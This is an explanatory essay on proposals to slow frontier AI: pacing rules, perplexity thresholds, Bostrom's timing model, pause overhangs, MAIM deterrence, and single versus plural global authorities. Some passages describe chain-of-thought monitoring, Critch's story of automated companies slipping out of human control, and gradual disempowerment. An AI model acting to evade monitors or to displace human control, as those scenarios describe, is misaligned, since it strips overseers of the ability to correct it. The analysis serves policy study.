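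Representative Ro Khanna has proposed a stricter rule than Amodei's. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Amodei's rule would let AI join the loop as soon as the wait ended.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei published his essay. They are less concerned with how fast AI improves than with how far it gets ahead of people. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The company therefore wants limits, which could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

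OpenAI also wants developers to show safeguards at each capability threshold. For the first threshold, it would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing. Its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

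### What perplexity measures

A week before OpenAI's statement, Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for basing the thresholds partly on perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity is lower when the model gives, on average, higher probabilities to the tokens that do come next.

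Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The natural logarithms of these numbers average −1.39. Dropping the minus sign gives the log-perplexity, 1.39, and raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 4. A model that gave equal probability to four tokens each time, including the correct one, would have the same perplexity. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

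Pachocki reported a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerge below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions. He expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. That makes it hard to choose a safe limit, because a regulator can't tell from the score which abilities a model will have.

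OpenAI's models may reach that range soon. The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, instead of the nearly three years it would take at the old rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it used little test data.

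Perplexity also misses a lot of progress. It measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that later teaches it to solve problems and write code. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improved what models could do without lowering their perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Perplexity also has a floor, because text is never fully predictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements near the floor to mean larger gains in intelligence, according to Mint's *Explained*.

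### Why laboratories' scores are hard to compare

Companies divide text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. This can change a model's perplexity even when two models predict a text equally well. For example, one model might treat a word as a single token and give it a probability of 1/4, while another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/4, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2.

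Measuring surprise per character would remove this distortion, but the results would still depend on the choice of text. OpenAI tested its models on a private sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Other companies use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data. A shared test would need to suit every company's models and stay out of their training data. Pachocki believes companies can find a way to compare their models if they commit to transparency.

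Until then, each company could at least publish its own trend. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, its closest rival, to publish similar data within two weeks, on 4 December, though no law required it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure an excellent research tool but says that a complete system of pacing would have to address its drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Neither company has yet agreed to a limit.

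### Objections to pacing

OpenAI's statement gives no number for any limit and doesn't say who would enforce one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki had also set no first limit or date. In OpenAI's defence, a number that one company picked before anyone could compare scores would mean little to the others, and Pachocki does want an industry standard to specify a first limit. Amodei leaves out the numbers too, but he says who should set them and would give regulators the power to block a model. This makes his proposal considerably stronger, because OpenAI's wouldn't stop a company that disagreed about whether its safeguards were sufficient.

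Zvi supports Amodei's principles but doubts that risk reports and audits would bind anyone. He can't see how to specify a report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game, and says Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and another that it actually follows. He also thinks companies have given embedded evaluators less than the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The best reply is that a regulator could block a model whatever the company's report said. But a regulator that depends on the company for information may not know when to do so, so Zvi is right to ask Amodei for more detail.

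Other critics see regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules in their own favour. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that regulating laboratories with large legal teams lets the incumbents write the rules and "close the club behind them". He also complains that Amodei gives officials a kill switch over AI without explaining who would control the officials. China's state-run Global Times likewise accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies", Alberto reports. Sceptics questioned Anthropic's motives before either essay appeared. When the company called for a coordinated slowdown in June, it had just filed confidentially to go public, and some sceptics saw a business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

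Amodei's exemption for smaller companies answers part of the charge. A start-up like Argil wouldn't have to follow the rules unless it built frontier models. If the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own trial does, it might even help challengers catch up by slowing the leaders, which a company seeking a monopoly would have little reason to want. But a company just reaching the frontier would find audits and licensed testing harder to afford than Anthropic would. Much would depend on whether the leading companies had a say in the tests and thresholds.

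Supporters of a ban think slowing down isn't enough, because if nobody can make superintelligence safe, it only delays the disaster. Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", Common Dreams reports. Sanders plans to revive his and Casar's bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders pushes plan to ward off AI 'catastrophe for humanity'*. Amodei replies that it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong.

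The two sides may be closer on capability thresholds than on the waiting period. If a regulator let no one past a threshold until they proved their model safe, pacing could become a halt at that level lasting decades. Pacing would slow development very little if the regulator accepted whatever safeguards companies had at the time.

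## The case against agreeing to slow down

Some opponents of an agreement to slow AI accept a high risk of extinction but argue that a long wait could still lose more life than it saves. Others expect a pause to end in a dangerous jump in AI capabilities, doubt that superintelligence is coming, or think states will restrain each other by threats. Some of these arguments weaken others, so an opponent can't simply combine them all.

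### Lives lost while waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He considers only what would be best for people alive today.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected life whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much superintelligence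 would extend people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Most supporters of a halt want to delay superintelligence, not rule it out forever, so Bostrom's timing model is more relevant. It gives everyone a yearly risk of death *m*<sub>0</sub> of 1/40 before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe, *P*(*t*), falls by a constant fraction each year as safety research advances. If the launch comes after *t* years, expected remaining life is:

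*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>) / *m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *P*(*t*)) / *m*<sub>1</sub>

The first term is the number of years people live while they wait. The second is 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of surviving the wait and by the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the risk is falling faster than *m*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *P*) − *m*<sub>1</sub> per year.

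If the risk today is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is falling by at least 1.9 percentage points a year. The risk falls slightly faster than that at first, but the decline soon slows, so the best delay is 8.1 months.

| Delay | Risk at launch | Expected remaining life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120.0 years |
| 8.1 months | 18.6% | 1,120.8 years |
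| 1 year | 18% | 1,120.6 years |
| 2 years | 16.2% | 1,117.9 years |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 1,094.3 years |

If only deaths are counted, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay. A fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the delay would result in about 50 million additional deaths, or 0.6% of a world population of roughly 8.2 billion. To save as many people, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.6 percentage points, even if superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths from its first day.

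Bostrom's model requires three times as much because its constant death rate implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. In reality, most people die late in life. Using the current death rate instead would raise the best delay in this example from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because people would age in the meantime. The short delay therefore results largely from the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate.

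Even with his death rate, the model's best delay isn't always short. With the same rate of safety progress, the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 9.4 years for an initial risk of 50% and 15.5 years for 95%. Someone as worried as Yudkowsky and Soares could use the table to defend Fithian's ten-year pause. The best delay also depends on values. In the 20% example, discounting future years at 3% lengthens it to 2.6 years, but if life after the launch is also twice as good, it falls to zero.

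Bostrom thinks a pause would help most just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they could then study that system. He recommends moving quickly until that point and then pausing briefly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in its main scenario, where a month's pause at the start of a period of very rapid progress multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.12. Pausing later in that period helps less, and after about 16 months it does harm, because the existing model is already dangerous to keep running and there is little remaining risk that new knowledge could prevent. Later pauses can help more than early ones if stronger models make safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects.

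The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. The omission matters because Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they lower the risk of extinction. Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. People's interests do differ, since an 80-year-old can't wait as long as a 20-year-old. The simplest model also implies that killing 97% of people for certain would be acceptable if the other 3% got 1,400 years each.

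Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own, and he concedes that the best delay could be much longer if weaker AI or ordinary medicine produced effective anti-ageing treatments. This is a serious problem for the argument from lost lives, because a halt could allow that work to continue, as the draft treaty does. Bostrom expects clinical trials to slow the benefits of AI that falls short of superintelligence. Trials would presumably slow a superintelligence's cures too, but in his timing model the death rate falls on the day the superintelligence is launched.

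### The jump after a pause

Another objection is that during a pause on training, factories would keep making more and better chips and researchers would keep finding better algorithms. Companies could then use all of it at once when the pause ended. People in the field call this unused capacity an overhang. The AI researcher Belrose (2023) made an early version of the argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She wanted AI to become more capable gradually, so that developers could learn from each system before building the next.

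An overhang wouldn't normally make AI more capable than it would have been without the pause. But companies would catch up in one big step instead of several small ones, and they would learn less on the way. Bostrom adds that society would have no chance to adapt to the systems in between.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. Suppose the pause lasts two years and better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Assume also, just for illustration, that the compute available for one training run would otherwise double each year.

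| What the pause restricts | Gain from chips | Gain from algorithms | Total jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 4 times | 9 times | 36 times |
| Training runs and the supply of chips | None | 9 times | 9 times |
| Training runs, chips and most research | None | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |

In the first case, the first training run after the pause would be as effective as one with 36 times the compute of the last run before it. The March 2023 open letter asked for this kind of pause, but at these rates its six months would have produced a jump of only about 2.4 times. The argument is much weaker against Fithian's proposal, which also restricts chips, and weakest against the draft treaty, which restricts research as well.

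AI-assisted research could make even a broad pause less effective. If it raised yearly algorithmic gains from threefold to sixfold, those gains would compound to 36-fold over a two-year pause, even if the pause completely froze the chip supply.

Governments could reduce the danger by ending the pause in stages. They might triple the permitted compute every few months and test the new models each time. But they would need to keep control over companies just when those companies had the most to gain from escaping it. Bostrom also worries that a pause governments described as temporary might never end.

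In the debate around *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, an opponent of pauses doubts that the industry's current financial and corporate structure would survive one. If he is right, investors would stop paying for new data centres, so less computing power would build up during the pause (the "overhang"). A pause could plausibly ruin the AI industry or leave it ready to leap ahead, but it's hard to see how it could do both.

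### Doubts about the danger

Belrose also rejected much of the theory behind the fear of AI, including the claim that AIs will rigidly maximise a goal. She described the analogy between training and evolution as debunked. In that analogy, evolution selected humans for reproducing but they ended up wanting other things, so an AI might end up with goals its developers never intended. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* predicts that alignment research would enter another "winter" during a pause, and that false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

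This point was stronger in 2023. Under most proposals, researchers could still experiment on GPT-6 Astra and similar models, although they couldn't check whether their methods work on more capable ones. The attack on Hugging Face also counts against Belrose's view, because it shows that current training can produce goals developers don't want, even though it doesn't show that AIs are rigid maximisers.

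Other sceptics doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence at all. They can point to the evidence from Hong and Naam that AI is still weak at real work.

A ban on superintelligence would do very little harm if nobody could build it, but a compute limit as low as the draft treaty's would still prohibit useful models. Capability thresholds suit these sceptics better, because if they are right, no model will ever reach the highest ones. Sceptics who are confident of this have little reason to oppose such a rule, apart from the cost of testing and the risk that regulators set the thresholds too low.

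Some people accept that AI is risky but think ordinary regulation can handle the risks. Andreessen Horowitz wants state laws to police harmful uses of AI. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 that "development is paramount" and that rules should make AI trustworthy without holding it back (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

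Ordinary regulation works well when people can recover from accidents and learn from them. Supporters of a halt say people couldn't do this with superintelligence. Rules about use also don't cover a company's internal tests. But ordinary regulation can include the power to block a product, as Amodei proposes for AI, so a sceptic could support much of his plan without believing in superintelligence.

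### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will hold each other back without a signed agreement. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

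If the United States started what looked like a final push to superintelligence, China would have two reasons to sabotage it. Success might give the United States weapons that make China's nuclear deterrent useless, and losing control of the system would put China in danger too. China might secretly corrupt a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally threaten to bomb the data centres. Expecting this, the United States wouldn't make the attempt, and the same reasoning would restrain China. There is some precedent, since the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

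For deterrence to work, each state has to be able to see what its rival is doing and disrupt it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think both conditions hold for now, because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and most AI companies have poor security. States also need some idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is full recursive self-improvement, though they think some ambiguity can help. Finally, states have to keep sabotage from turning into war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

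Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American think tank RAND, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. In a passage of *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. If success is worth *V* and sabotage does harm *C* on top of the lost project, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is greater than *C* / (*C* + *V*). Any chance is enough when *C* is zero, and a chance above 20% is enough when *C* is a quarter of *V*. The deterrent must therefore come from additional harm, such as wider attacks, but threatening that harm also makes war more likely.

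Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that couldn't be deterred, because sabotage would delay its project and protecting the project would take money from research. That is plausible, but states would then have to carry out attacks instead of just threatening them. They also argue that a race to superintelligence would provoke sabotage whether or not anyone adopted MAIM, and that agreed signals would at least make the sabotage less chaotic.

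David Abecassis of MIRI, who helped write the draft treaty, objects that full recursive self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that states could choose earlier red lines. But AI is taking over research gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to respond to. Even with access inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate how much AI was accelerating research, and a foreign intelligence service would probably find it even harder to tell when humans were no longer involved.

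Sabotage could also become harder over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient so that conflict is less tempting. Their proposal conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable.

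MAIM and the draft treaty overlap. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM's threats will push states towards inspections and enforceable agreements, and the draft treaty would allow sabotage and even military strikes as a last resort. Under the treaty, though, governments would agree on limits before anyone attacked, and inspectors could often settle a false alarm. The treaty seems safer, but it requires the United States and China to agree first.

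### What Washington and Beijing object to

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted the case for slowing down. Trump rejected a slowdown on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*. He says he worries about losing ground to China. The same day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and called for "open and inclusive" development, Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports. He was answering a question that also mentioned Amodei calling Chinese AI a threat to American security, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin,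 complained in an article published that weekend that some countries use talk of national security to keep advanced technology from others. Guo didn't say whether China would join a slowdown on equal terms, which Amodei's plan doesn't offer because it would keep the American controls on chips.

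## The case for a single authority

A body with power over both the United States and China could end their deadlock by restraining both at once. Some people think only such a body could control dangerous AI for long, because independent states keep an agreement only while it suits them.

### The singleton

The extreme form of such a body would be the singleton that Bostrom described in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). It would be able to prevent threats to its rule and would control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would all qualify. A singleton could enforce only a few background rules and otherwise leave people to run their own lives, so that they hardly noticed it.

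All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom thinks they could be good, bad or neutral, and warns that a bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. He also thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form, partly because people have moved from bands to cities to nations to international organisations. That trend is weak evidence, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, largely because empires broke up.

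### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No ball can be put back, because a technology can't be uninvented. Nuclear weapons turned out to need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

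The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

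- States can't watch their people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Most are self-interested to some degree, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

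| Type of vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction becomes easy for small groups (type 1) | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing |
| Powerful actors gain from destructive acts (type 2a) | A nuclear first strike that the attacker survives | Global governance |
| Many people gain from slightly harmful acts (type 2b) | Global warming several times worse than expected | Global governance, to make every state regulate |
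| A technology carries a hidden risk (type 0) | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution |

Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless. An open-weight model that could help anyone design a pandemic virus would be closer to type 1.

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds most of them too weak. Giving up technological progress altogether would be a catastrophe in itself. Changing people's motives wouldn't help much against a type 1 danger. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. Halving that number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands. If the number of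 attackers needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three powers of ten, halving the number of attackers lowers it by 0.3 of a power of ten. That reduces the chance of devastation by 0.3/3, or 10 percentage points. Across six powers of ten, the reduction is 5 points.

That leaves policing and global governance. To show what effective policing might require, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. But policing within countries wouldn't restrain the states themselves, and a state that valued privacy might refuse to police its people this way. If one malicious group could release a virus that killed billions, a single refusal would endanger everyone. Bostrom concludes that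 a general ability to survive black balls would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He also leaves open whether the case for these powers outweighs their dangers, including capture by a harmful ideology. The argument supports fairly narrow powers to stop acts that almost everyone opposes and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. He suggests that governments might start with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biology laboratories.

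Bostrom argues against waiting for a clear danger before building a surveillance system. The Cold War superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them and still didn't disarm. The system would take years to build, while a new weapon might emerge with only days of warning. One compromise would be to build the system and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits this could become "turnkey totalitarianism".

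A single authority would be least useful against a hidden risk. In what Bostrom calls type 0 cases, a technology's developers would go ahead even if they were fully coordinated, because they would wrongly expect the benefits to outweigh the costs. If researchers mistakenly believed that they had solved alignment, a world authority could make the same fatal error as a company, although it would at least have no rival hurrying it.

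### How competing powers could fail without a villain

Other researchers argue that competing companies and states could lose control of AI even if none of them wanted to do anything destructive. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about companies that buy software to recommend business decisions. Managers find that it can also run their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and energy start trading mostly with one another, faster than regulators can follow. They sell people cheap goods, so it's hard to prove in court that they do any harm. By the time people see that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen eventually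 run out.

In one of Critch's variations, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies, and stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose influence. Each version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever automates fastest. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one company might not be enough, since another could take its place, so someone would have to reduce the competitive pressure.

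The story doesn't fully explain why AI managers that served their shareholders would let them run out of air. Perhaps company boards would stop checking the AI's decisions because checking made them slower than their rivals, and small errors would accumulate. People could plausibly lose control of their companies that way. Extinction is harder to explain, because all the shareholders would want breathable air, and AI that served them well should warn them before it ran out.

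*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar decline that could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people largely because they need people. In the United States, for instance, labour receives around 60% of national income, and consumer spending is around 70% of it.

The process starts when AI does most work better and more cheaply. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't. Workers who lose their wages also lose influence as consumers, and more of the economy produces things for AI systems and their operators. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early wage growth wouldn't show that people were safe.

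Governments would then collect more of their taxes from AI companies and less from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens. A government with AI police and soldiers also wouldn't have to worry about them refusing an order. Culture could change similarly. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology whatever it did to people.

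Each change would make the others harder to stop. AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. If a government taxed them and paid everyone an income, people would have money but would depend on a state that no longer needed them. A country could limit AI's role to protect its citizens' influence, but it would fall behind countries that didn't. The countries with the strongest economies might be those where people had the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think such limits would depend on international coordination, and even then would mostly delay the loss of influence.

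*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled or governments halted it, the process might stop while people still had some power. Voters could also act early to protect their position, but they would have to recognise the danger during what might be an economic boom.

Critch wants more cooperative ways for companies and states to deal with one another, which need not involve a central authority. The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* could even count against having a central authority. A world authority that ran the most capable AI would need people's work, taxes and military service even less than a national government would. It might remove the competition that pushes people aside, but it would need some other reason to keep serving them.

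### Proposals for one international project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most direct proposal for a single AI developer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper proposes giving an international consortium a monopoly on advanced AI and prohibiting training above a compute limit everywhere else. The suggested limit is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which the MIRI draft treaty later used. Cloud-computing companies would have to block larger runs, and member states would track AI chips and withhold them from countries that didn't join or comply.

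Researchers at MAGIC would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4 that they could prove safe, and would move to stronger models only if they succeeded. The site would be as secure as a nuclear weapons facility and disconnected from the internet, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralised, secret research could slow work on safety, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

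Any country could join, and all members would share the benefits. The first benefits might be medical discoveries, which cost little to share, followed much later by profits from general-purpose AI. But only vetted scientists would have access to the most advanced research, because a method that makes a small model safer and more capable might also make a large one more dangerous. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, promises democratic oversight and would let development go ahead once world leaders and AI experts judged it safe and beneficial.

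Other plans take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. Each CERN member state has one vote on its council, richer members pay more, and scientists publish their results. A "CERN for AI" could pool public money and computing power without stopping anyone else from developing AI. CERN has no legal monopoly on large particle colliders and hardly needs one, because colliders cost so much and earn so little. Frontier AI is expensive too, but several companies can afford it and expect to profit, so a shared laboratory wouldn't replace them unless governments also restricted their work.

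William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought proposed a more commercial model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was the international organisation that built a global network of communications satellites from 1964. Members' votes depended on their investment, and the United States began with about 61% of the votes. This gave it a reason to share the technology instead of building a network alone. The same arrangement might persuade the United States to join an AI project, but it would be much less attractive to China.

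| Model | Who decides | Who benefits | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | World leaders and AI experts | All member countries | Vetted researchers |
| CERN | Member states, with one vote each | Anyone who can use the published results | Scientists from many countries |
| Intelsat | Members, with votes weighted by investment | Investors and users of the network | Countries that pay to use it |

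### The Baruch Plan

The nearest precedent for a world monopoly on a dangerous technology is the plan that the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that produced material for bombs. It would license and inspect safer uses and help countries benefit from nuclear power. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

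The United States offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before any system of control was set up. It also refused to give up its veto or let foreigners run part of its economy, and it expected the Americans and their allies to dominate the authority. Stalin already had a bomb programme. In July, during the negotiations, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, which probably made agreement harder. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

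In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) conclude from this history that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be fragile and cynical. They also find that secrecy can hinder cooperation and that technical experts need political skill to have much influence. Bostrom notes that most of the scientists who built the American bomb favoured plans like Baruch's, but by then they had little say.

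The dispute over timing could easily return with AI. China would have to stop training its own models while American researchers kept what they had learned from building better ones. The United States would have to share its lead before it could be sure that China had stopped. In one respect the problem is easier than it was in 1946, because China already has capable developers and so has more to offer in a bargain. In another it is harder, because private companies already sell AI to the public, which was not true of atomic bombs.

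### If a major power stays out

A monopoly removes competition only if every major power joins. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that MAGIC needs wide membership, but they don't address whether a worldwide moratorium is politically feasible. If the United States and its allies merged their projects and China stayed out, two government-backed projects might replace several competing companies. Negotiations might be simpler with two sides, but both governments would have more money and prestige at stake.

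Withholding chips from an outsider would give members time, perhaps years, but the outsider would have a strong reason to make its own. Members might also leave once they had learned enough to continue alone. MAGIC's secrecy would make that harder, but most countries would have to trust a laboratory they couldn't enter.

Bostrom acknowledges that one superpower could also become dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else in an emergency. That wouldn't require China and the United States to agree. But if the dominance came from AI, one of them would first have to win the race that a single authority is supposed to prevent.

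## The case for many independent centres of control

A country that won the race to superintelligence could perhaps stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, but nobody could then stop that country. People who want power to stay divided consider that unchecked power the greater danger. They would rather have independent governments and companies that will often fail to agree than depend on one ruler staying good.

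### Tyranny without rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan made the historical argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake human nature through terror and control of nearly everything people do. In the twentieth century they killed more than 100 million civilians. The main ones lasted only decades, and Caplan asks whether their short duration was inevitable or lucky.

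Nazi Germany was the only one of the three regimes Caplan examines that fell to foreign armies. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and communist rule was very secure while they were starving millions of people. Their successors changed course. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he couldn't contain. He thinks new leaders often softened these regimes mainly because freer countries existed alongside them. High officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system.

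A totalitarian state can hide better ways of life abroad by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then learns more slowly than its neighbours, who may eventually become strong enough to remove it. Under a totalitarian world government, officials would never see a better way of life, and the state could stagnate without anyone overtaking it. Caplan expects that a few totalitarian states with no free rivals would also be stable. In his account, the stability of totalitarianism depends on whether at least one country stays free, which is more likely when there are many countries.

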